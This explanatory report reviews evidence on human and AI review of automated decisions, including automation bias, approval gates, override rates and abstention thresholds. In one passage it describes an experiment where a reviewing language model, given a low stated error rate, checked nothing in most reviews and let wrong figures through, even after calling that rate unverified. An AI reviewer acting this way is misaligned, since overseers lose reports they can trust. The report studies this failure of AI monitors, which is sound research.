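Cheng and Cheng suggest triggers for human review such as a large financial effect, low confidence or a case unlike those the model was trained on. Pan and Hou combine several signals into a score from 0 to 1. The type of operation counts for 35 per cent, the number of things affected and whether the task crosses organisational boundaries for 25 per cent each, and the recent failure rate of similar tasks for 15 per cent. An agent can't lower the risk level of an action it proposes. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a vendor's proposal by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), would likewise keep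 approval rules outside the agent.

Scores like this need testing with real cases. Under Pan and Hou's rule as printed, any task that changes data is checked below the strictest level, however high its score. But they also write that large batches of changes should get the strictest checks. The software may well apply the right checks, but an office that copied the printed formula would under-check the tasks it worried about most.

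If the gate holds every proposed refusal for review, and only refusals, the office doesn't have to trust the model's confidence to decide which refusals a person sees. Reviewers also spend their time on the decisions where a mistake could leave someone without a home.

When the gate covers only refusals, nobody sees the wrong approvals. Zeloni and colleagues' release tool has the same weakness, since consultants review only the versions it does not promote. In simulations where the new version was worse than the old one, the tool still promoted it 22 to 35 per cent of the time on its stricter setting and 30 to 44 per cent on its looser one. The stricter setting also held back more versions that were no worse, 24 to 49 per cent compared with 17 to 39. The housing office would need to check a random sample of approvals separately to learn how many are wrong. It would also have to send lapsed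 applications through the gate, since they amount to refusals.

### What the reviewer needs

Jarmak takes four conditions for an effective gate from a framework that Sterz and colleagues published in 2024. The failures in the table are invented.

| Condition | What it means | How the housing office could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can stop or change this action | Letters go to the printer at five o'clock whether or not anyone has signed them |
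| Epistemic access | The reviewer can see the evidence and the consequences before deciding | The screen shows the score but not the tenancy agreement |
| Self-control | The reviewer can exercise judgement without a forced default or an impossible queue | Unanswered refusals count as approved after 48 hours |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer means to look for the risk in question and is prepared to do so | The reviewer thinks the job is to correct the wording of the letter |

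Nobody has shown that meeting all four conditions makes a gate work. Jarmak says the framework lacks empirical validation and that each organisation has to test its own gate. The conditions are still useful for finding gates that cannot work, such as one where the reviewer can't stop the printer and so has no control over the refusal, however carefully she reads the file.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give an example from hiring in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants gives each person a suitability score from 0 to 100 per cent. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which can lower an applicant's score. These errors are more common when English is not the applicant's first language.

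The manager therefore needs more than the score. In the example, a warning tool reports the sound quality and the share of words the software got wrong. The manager can then ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. Doing so requires training in judging applicants and in reading the score, and enough time to watch the video. Gaube and colleagues note that large numbers of applicants and limited time could leave bad assessments undetected.

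The manager is also responsible for filling the post quickly. If a transcript looks odd, watching the 20-minute interview may be the right decision and still count against the manager at the end of the month. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward reviewers for quickly accepting a system's outputs. An organisation that wants real review has to allow time for overrides in its targets and not treat each one as the reviewer's error. It can still investigate overrides that turn out badly, provided it investigates in the same way when a reviewer accepts the system's output and that turns out badly.

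Even a good manager sees one applicant at a time. A low score for a woman with a Polish accent may look reasonable on its own, while the average for everyone with that accent shows that something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish layers of oversight. The manager provides real-time oversight of individual applicants. A technician provides systemic oversight by comparing scores across groups and can stop the model if they diverge. Compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a fairness problem and can also stop the model. People in each layer have to tell the others what they find, since otherwise the technician may never hear about the odd transcripts.

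The example also shows where to put the gate. If the manager looks only at the 20 highest scores, everyone else is rejected without review, even though a person chose whom to invite. A gate on rejections would require someone to review the low scores too, or at least those with a warning about the transcript.

### One reviewer or two?

Suppose one reviewer catches 70 per cent of wrong refusals. Adding a second, equally good reviewer who works independently would raise the total to 91 per cent, because both would miss only 9 per cent (30 per cent of 30 per cent). But people who know that a colleague has checked a file may check it less carefully. If the second reviewer caught only 20 per cent of what the first missed, the total would be 76 per cent for nearly twice the work. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they wrote down the roles in their hiring example, where two designated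 overseers could each leave a problem to the other.

When two people review a case, the second should not see the first one's decision. The office also needs a rule for disagreements. It could let either reviewer approve an application alone but require both to agree before refusing one. This saves time because the second review is unnecessary whenever the first reviewer approves, but it also lets one lenient reviewer grant an allowance that nobody else has checked. For most offices, it makes sense to reserve two-person review for cases where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

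### Before or after seeing the system's answer?

If a reviewer sees the recommendation "refuse: rent over limit" before she reads the documents, she knows which page to open, but she may stop once she finds the rent figure and miss the line about heating. Alternatively, she can record a provisional decision from the documents, then see the recommendation and make a final decision. The system stores both decisions, so the office can later check how often she changed her decision after seeing the recommendation.

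This takes longer because she has to work through the whole file without help. Jarmak cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which measures that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Reviewers who resent the extra step may enter a quick guess and wait for the model's answer.

Another problem with a gate on refusals only is that the reviewer knows the model's recommendation before she opens the file, even if the screen hides it. To prevent this, the office would have to mix in cases that the model would approve. Adding 300 a month at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, a fifth of the reviewers' time, but it would also provide the sample of approvals that the office needs anyway.

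### Reasons for overrides, or for agreement too?

If a reviewer has to write a paragraph to override the system but can agree with one click, a busy reviewer has a reason to agree. Many organisations would ask for an explanation of an override because it departs from the expected result. Requiring a reason for agreeing as well removes the difference in effort. At 30 seconds for each of the 1,500 refusals, giving reasons would take 12.5 hours a month.

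Jarmak points out that a reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" with a tick. A better question asks for something the reviewer can find only in the evidence, such as which months the payslips cover. A reviewer with the file of the woman who changed jobs in March would have to write "January to March", and would then have good reason to ask about the other nine months. But experienced reviewers may learn to type whatever the form accepts, so the office would have to compare a sample of the answers with the files.

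## How often do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Catch rates vary so much between studies that an organisation can't safely assume one study's rate will apply to its own reviewers. In one experiment, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another, law students who checked court files with an AI's help found 17 of 18 requests for too much money. The task, the evidence on the screen, the time available and the employer's targets all affect how many mistakes reviewers catch.

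### Professionals given wrong advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, physicians trained to evaluate language models' output critically still made less accurate diagnoses when some of the advice they were offered was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial's 44 physicians, who had completed 20 hours of training on language models. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group given sound advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment.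 Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. But half of the misled group's cases came with good advice, so the loss on the other half was probably larger than the average across all its cases.

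*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

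| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced reviewers did better, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time. The researchers simulated the product, and its error rate of 12 in 40 would be very high for a product in clinical use. The figures therefore show how far people can be misled rather than how often this happens in hospitals.

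A study of hiring found similar results. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI that sometimes favoured one racial group. Without the AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose candidates from each group at about the same rate. With a strongly biased one, they chose the group it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters, and their careers did not depend on their choices.

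People may defer to advice regardless of who gives it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. Seeing a colleague's decision may therefore mislead a second reviewer in much the same way as seeing the model's.

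Some groups reject correct AI advice more often than they accept incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the general public with cadets at the United States Military Academy and found this pattern in both groups, with a significant difference between the two kinds of error. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the AI fails to mention. Its results suggest that warning reviewers only against trusting the model could make their decisions worse.

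### Does adding a person improve on the model?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as classifying a case, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combinations also did better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it.

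That finding shows that a reviewer can make a good model's decisions less accurate. It doesn't show that an organisation should drop its reviewers, because the organisation often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the model is better, and the average hides cases in which only a person could have noticed what was missing.

Later trials have had mixed results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored a median of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance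 on patient care tasks*, tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions. Lijo (2026) reports in *Counting the Bandages* that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 per cent higher but took about two minutes longer per case.

Measuring only speed can hide a loss of accuracy. Lijo also reanalyses an experiment in which management consultants tackled a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 per cent got the answer right. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6 per cent were right. A third group, given both GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0 per cent were right.

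### A court where assistance improved review

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which grants the claim without a trial. Only 6 per cent of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 randomly sampled requests. The court had rejected none of them on the requirements studied, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. No AI had advised the court, so automation bias cannot explain the misses.

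Worledge and colleagues then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes to review each case file, which averaged about 55 pages. Half of the students also saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to their source pages. Averaged across requirements, these students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others (a relative gain of 6.0 per cent), and they were 25.9 per cent faster. The next table shows how many defective files each group caught across 204 reviews.

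| Type of defect | Defective files | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Should have reduced the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Needed an amended complaint | 44 | 38 | 39 |

Assistance barely changed how many defects students caught, except when the defect was a request for too much money. Much of the gain came from students faulting fewer files that needed no amendment. They accepted 82 per cent of these files with the assistant and 69 per cent without it.

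The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though on several requirements they followed a few wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students would have got right. With the assistant, they were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the advantage was not statistically significant. This is still better than we would expect from Vaccaro's average, probably because the answers were easy to check. A student who read that the last payment was in December 2022 could check the quoted page, whereas a housing reviewer who sees a score of 22 has no source to check it against.

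The students were new to the task, and they had more than twice as long per file as court staff. The website also marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied when time ran out, which may have hurt the slower group's results. The study shows that assisted review can beat unassisted review, but the court would have to run its own trial to learn how its attorneys would do with four minutes per file.

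### Why a low override rate proves little

Many organisations know only how often their reviewers override the system. Polish job centres used software until 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, Jędrzej Niklas reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Neither figure measures how often the staff or the doctors were right.

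The override rate combines three unknowns. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers overturn and *f* the share of right ones that they overturn, then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the invented housing office, reviewers see 1,500 recommended refusals a month. An override rate of 1 per cent, or 15 cases, could arise in any of these ways:

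| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overturned | Right ones overturned | Wrong refusals sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewers | 16 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewers | 150 | 15 | 0 | 135 |
| Fair model, reviewers who guess | 50 | 0 | 15 | 50 |

The director cannot use the 15 overrides to tell these offices apart. She needs to know which recommendations were wrong, either from an independent check of a random sample or from seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the queue.

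A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study how reviewers respond to a system's mistakes. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and for a time the system miscalculated some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated them and found that staff had been less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they did not have to rely on the score.

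Field evidence from medicine is mixed. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record. But *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of physicians who had not. The physicians apparently weren't copying the chatbot's text, but this doesn't show whether they caught its mistakes.

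### nH Predict and the 1 per cent target

UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, sells private Medicare plans to older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The program made this estimate by comparing details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of about six million earlier patients.

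Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that case managers followed each patient's progress and company physicians issued the denials that ended payment. According to internal documents and former employees, company managers first expected staff to keep stays within 3 per cent of the estimate, then tightened the target to 1 per cent in 2023. Employees who missed it risked discipline or dismissal.

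One per cent of a 20-day estimate is less than five hours. If the target applied to a case manager's average, anyone who allowed one patient three extra days had to take those days from other patients. Employees could disagree with the program in individual cases, but not often without losing their jobs, so their close agreement with its estimates does not show that the estimates were right.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The insurer stopped paying for his nursing home care after a few weeks, and his family paid for about a year until he died. The complaint alleges that the company used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for families and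 care providers.

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. The plan documents had stated that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims, and did not mention AI. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

The complaint also attributes a 90 per cent error rate to nH Predict, because patients won about nine in ten appeals. But only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and they may have had unusually strong cases, so their success rate doesn't give the error rate among patients who didn't appeal.

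### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the bias partly to a preference for mental shortcuts and partly to a belief that the system's judgement is better than one's own. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result. In earlier cancer screening research, which *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes, wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers that they had detected without help. This is the clearest evidence that advice can make people miss things they would otherwise notice.

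Rare errors are hard to find even without AI advice. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A more accurate model can therefore make reviewers less attentive. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tested 181 professional recruiters and found that those given a better AI put in less effort and assessed applicants less accurately than those given a weaker one.

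Some of this inattention is reasonable, because checking takes time. Lijo models a reviewer who weighs the minutes spent checking against the minutes lost to a missed mistake. Let *κ* be the average minutes needed to find an existing mistake, *R* the minutes needed to repair it and *C* the minutes lost if it gets through. Checking is not worth the time when the error rate is below a threshold of *κ* / (*C* − *R*). Above that threshold, the best checking time is *κ* ln(error rate / threshold).

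With Lijo's illustrative values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85 per cent. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the reviewer should check each one for about 12 minutes and will catch roughly 92 per cent of the mistakes. A reviewer who believes only 1 per cent are wrong will check each one for 50 seconds and catch about 15 per cent of the mistakes. The model assumes that each case has at most one important mistake and that the reviewer searches at a steady rate. Lijo has not tested it on people.

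Workload limits checking even when reviewers know the true error rate. In a workshop described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process was used to speed up payment for routine treatment and did not deny anyone care.

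More time will not help a reviewer who has only the information the model had. If a file contains payslips from one job and doesn't mention a second, the reviewer may still accept the model's answer after half an hour of careful reading. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. One requirement in the Los Angeles study, that the documents prove every sale of the debt from one company to the next, took substantial reasoning as well as searching to check. Students caught half of the defects in that requirement with or without the assistant, although there were only six.

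Incentives determine how much of the loss from a mistake falls on the reviewer. In Lijo's model, a missed mistake means a loss of 600 minutes, but that loss often falls on someone else. If the housing reviewer personally loses only 20 minutes over a wrong refusal, with the other values unchanged, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, so she would have no selfish reason to check anything unless more than half of the recommendations were wrong. Most reviewers care about more than their own time, but a productivity target makes careful checking count against them. Software developers make a similar trade-off. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use AI agents and finds that they aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

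### When the reviewer is also a model

Lijo's experiment on excessive trust tested AI models, not people. One language model drafted short financial briefs with nine figures each, and another reviewed them. The reviewing model could look up the original company filings one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 600.

Lijo put a wrong figure into 30 per cent of 40 draft briefs. When he gave the reviewing model the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When he gave it a rate of 3 per cent, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. The model had followed its instructions correctly, because checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, while a 3 per cent chance of losing 600 minutes meant an expected loss of only 18 minutes.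 It corrected the wrong figure in every review where it looked up a line that exposed the error.

Lijo also tried telling the model to treat the stated record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3 per cent figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment provides no direct evidence about human reviewers, who aren't usually given prices for their attention. It matters to any organisation that uses a second model as a reviewer, because an out-of-date accuracy figure in the instructions could stop that model from checking.

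### Reviewers disagree about what a mistake is

Measuring these catch rates requires knowing which decisions were wrong. That is clear in a debt case, where the filing date is either within the legal time limit or not, but less clear for medical decisions. Chen and colleagues asked ten annotators with clinical backgrounds to rate the same 50 AI decisions, all of which an AI judge had flagged as a first error in a patient's care. Their agreement on whether a decision contained an error had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28.

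Fleiss' kappa measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The calculation starts by pairing up the raters and finding the share of pairs that gave the same answer, averaged over all cases. It then works out how often two answers would match if raters chose at random in the same overall proportions:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

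A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If, for instance, raters can answer only yes or no and 60 per cent of all answers are yes, two random answers match 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A kappa of 0.28 then corresponds to observed agreement of about 65 per cent, so two clinicians would disagree about whether there was an error in roughly one comparison in three.

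Agreement was even lower on whether the decision carried moderate or severe potential harm (0.16) and on whether it was clinically unacceptable (0.04). Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, because chance agreement is high when nearly all of them give the same answer to nearly every case. The sample also contained no decisions that the AI judge had considered sound, so the pilot doesn't show that clinicians disagree this much about ordinary care.

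One expert's opinion is a weak standard for judging whether a reviewer was right. If an auditor says a reviewer should have overturned a decision, another auditor might have agreed with the reviewer. In their main study, Chen and colleagues used three annotators for each decision and sent the widest disagreements, 23 per cent of decisions, to a senior physician. The housing office could similarly have three caseworkers separately decide a sample of files before it uses the results to judge its reviewers. Where the caseworkers disagree, the cause is probably an unclear rule rather than a careless reviewer.

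### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight that most of them require. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they let an agency adopt an unreliable or unjust system and defend it by pointing to the official who has the last word. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the agency that chose the system and the vendor that built it.

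Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification and evidence before the agency could proceed.

One reply to Green is that oversight that fails is often badly designed. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective gate follow this approach. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, for instance by having several people decide together and limiting how long they serve. These proposals answer Green only if somebody measures whether they work, which is close to what Green asks for.

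The Los Angeles study supports a different reply, that the existing human process may be worse. The court rejected none of the six defective requests in a sample of 92, so its record is a poor argument against automation. But the study compared human review with and without assistance, and a person still made the final decision, so it does not show that a court could do without a human reviewer.

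Institutional oversight, Green's preferred remedy, can also legitimise a bad system. Australian ministers, for example, defended Robodebt by citing the Ombudsman's 2017 report. Green is most convincing on the burden of proof. An organisation that cites its reviewers as a safeguard should be able to say what share of mistakes they catch, but few organisations can.

### Which remedies have a measured effect?

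Asking reviewers to judge a case before seeing the system's recommendation may reduce justified reliance on the system as well as over-reliance. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and this step makes reviewers reject 20 more of the wrong ones and 40 more of the right ones, it adds a net 20 mistakes. The step could still be worthwhile for recommended refusals, where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

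Some evidence supports prompts that direct reviewers' attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had deliberate errors in the recommendation. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three other kinds of language model. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light is also effectively a second opinion, and it will stay green if all the models make the same mistake.

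Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes evidence that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make an answer easy to verify. The linked quotations in Los Angeles make answers easy to verify. A fluent paragraph about why an applicant probably earns too much gives the reviewer nothing to check against the payslips.

General training has a weak record. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still did worse with flawed advice, although the study had no untrained group to show whether they would have done even worse without it. The consultants who received an overview of prompting did worse than those who had only the model. Practice on known errors looks more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen some of the aid's failures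 in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but the training did not remove the risk completely. The housing office has reason to try this training, but it would need to measure the effect because the study was small and its task was very different.

Even after a reviewer catches a mistake, it may remain if the reviewer returns the case to the model without saying what is wrong. Chen and colleagues tested this on 150 errors by medical AI systems. Telling the system to reconsider resolved 24.8 per cent of them, hardly more than the 24.0 per cent that disappeared with no feedback. Feedback that named the problem and gave the right action and the reason for it resolved 73.6 per cent. But new and potentially unsafe problems followed 30.2 per cent of these detailed corrections, compared with 19.7 per cent of the instructions to reconsider, so the reviewer has to check the whole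 corrected case again.

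## When should a model decline to assess a case?

When a model declines a case, it spares caseworkers a possibly misleading recommendation, but they then have to spend time assessing the case themselves, and a model that declined every case would be useless. The housing office therefore has to decide how uncertain an assessment must be before a person takes over.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) studied when a machine that reads printed characters should refuse to identify one. Chow assigned a weight to each kind of error, to refusals and to correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected weight.

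Suppose that a wrong decision costs €200 on average, a caseworker's review costs €10, and the caseworker is always right. Let *p* be the probability that the model's assessment of an application is right. Letting the assessment stand costs nothing if it is right and €200 if it is wrong, so the expected cost is 200 × (1 − *p*). A review costs €10 in either case. The model should therefore abstain when:

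200 × (1 − *p*) > 10

1 − *p* > 0.05

*p* < 0.95

At a confidence of 0.90, the expected cost of an error is €20, so a review saves €10. At 0.99, the expected cost is €2, so a review wastes €8. At 0.95, reviewing the case costs the same as not reviewing it.

The general threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) simplifies the rule by setting the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of abstaining to *c*. The model abstains if its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. Here *c* is 10/200, or 0.05.

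If a review cost €50, the threshold would fall to 0.75. If an error cost €2,000, it would rise to 0.995. The office may therefore need one threshold for approvals and another for refusals. It also has to count the applicant's losses, because a wrong refusal saves the office money and would otherwise look like a benefit. Chow's rule doesn't override the director's ban on automatic refusals.

Real caseworkers make mistakes too, and the office would have to add the expected cost of those mistakes to the €10.

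### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe how an abstention rule performs over many cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the model assesses, and selective risk is the error rate among them. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define them formally. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer for case *x* and *y* the right answer. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the model assesses the case and 0 if it abstains. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E denotes the average over all cases:

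coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) × *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)]

Suppose the office runs its model on 10,000 past applications with complete evidence and compares the answers with the correct outcomes.

| Model's confidence | Applications | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.95 | 7,000 | 70 | 1% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Below 0.80 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

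It can then work out what each threshold would have done. The last column counts €200 for each error and €10 for each review.

| The model abstains | Coverage | Errors that take effect | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 570 | 5.7% | €114,000 |
| Below 0.80 | 90% | 270 | 3% | €64,000 |
| Below 0.95 | 70% | 70 | 1% | €44,000 |
| Always | 0% | 0 | Undefined | €100,000 |

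The first 1,000 reviews prevent 300 errors, and the next 2,000 prevent only 200. Those 2,000 are still worthwhile, because an error costs as much as 20 reviews and they prevent one error for every ten reviews. If a review cost €25, abstaining only below 0.80 would be the cheapest of the four options, at €79,000 compared with €89,000 for abstaining below 0.95.

With a threshold of 0.95, an application that only just passes has a 5 per cent chance of error. Most of the 7,000 accepted applications are well above the threshold, so their average error rate is lower, at 1 per cent.

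An organisation that cannot put a number on the loss from an error can instead set a maximum selective risk and seek the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest selective risk. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The model accepts cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off and abstains on those above it, sometimes choosing at random for cases exactly at the cut-off.

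### Comparing models at different coverage

A supplier can advertise almost any error rate if it doesn't also have to state the coverage. Suppose the office's model has a 1 per cent error rate at 70 per cent coverage, and a rival model has 1.5 per cent at 90 per cent. At 90 per cent coverage, the office's model has a 3 per cent error rate, twice the rival's. The rival would let through 135 errors and need 1,000 reviews, for a total cost of €37,000, compared with €44,000 for the office's model at 70 per cent coverage.

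A fairer comparison plots selective risk at every level of coverage. The area under this risk-coverage curve reduces the plot to one number, and a smaller area is better. According to Franc and colleagues, the area is the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random, with every level equally likely. The housing office would instead set coverage according to its staffing. If it has enough caseworkers for 30 per cent of applications, it needs the model with the lowest risk at 70 per cent coverage, which may not be the model with the smallest area.

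The area also reflects both how accurate a model is overall and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that makes few errors will have a small area even if its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) separates the two by comparing each model with an ideal version that has the same overall accuracy but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The office's model is right on 94.3 per cent of applications, so the ideal version could cover up to 94.3 per cent without an error. At 90 per cent coverage, the ideal version would have no errors and the real model has an error rate of 3 per cent, so the gap of 3 percentage points is entirely due to poor ranking.

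The ideal is often out of reach. Some cases remain uncertain on the available facts, so no ranking could place all their errors last.

### What calibration can fix

Chow's rule needs a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Cases are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin.

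Suppose the model gives the 2,000 applications in the middle band a confidence of 0.97 but is right on only 90 per cent of them, while its other confidence scores are accurate. If those applications have their own bin, the expected calibration error is only 0.2 × 0.07, or 0.014. But all 2,000 now pass the 0.95 threshold, including 200 errors, and the total cost rises from €44,000 to €64,000.

Recalibration can repair this. If the office checks past outcomes and converts a stated 0.97 into 0.90, the threshold works again, but the office still cannot tell which 200 of the 2,000 are wrong. Rabanser and Papernot point out that if a correction keeps the cases in the same order, the system accepts the same cases at any given coverage and makes the same errors. To do better at 70 per cent coverage, the office would need a confidence measure that ranks the cases differently.

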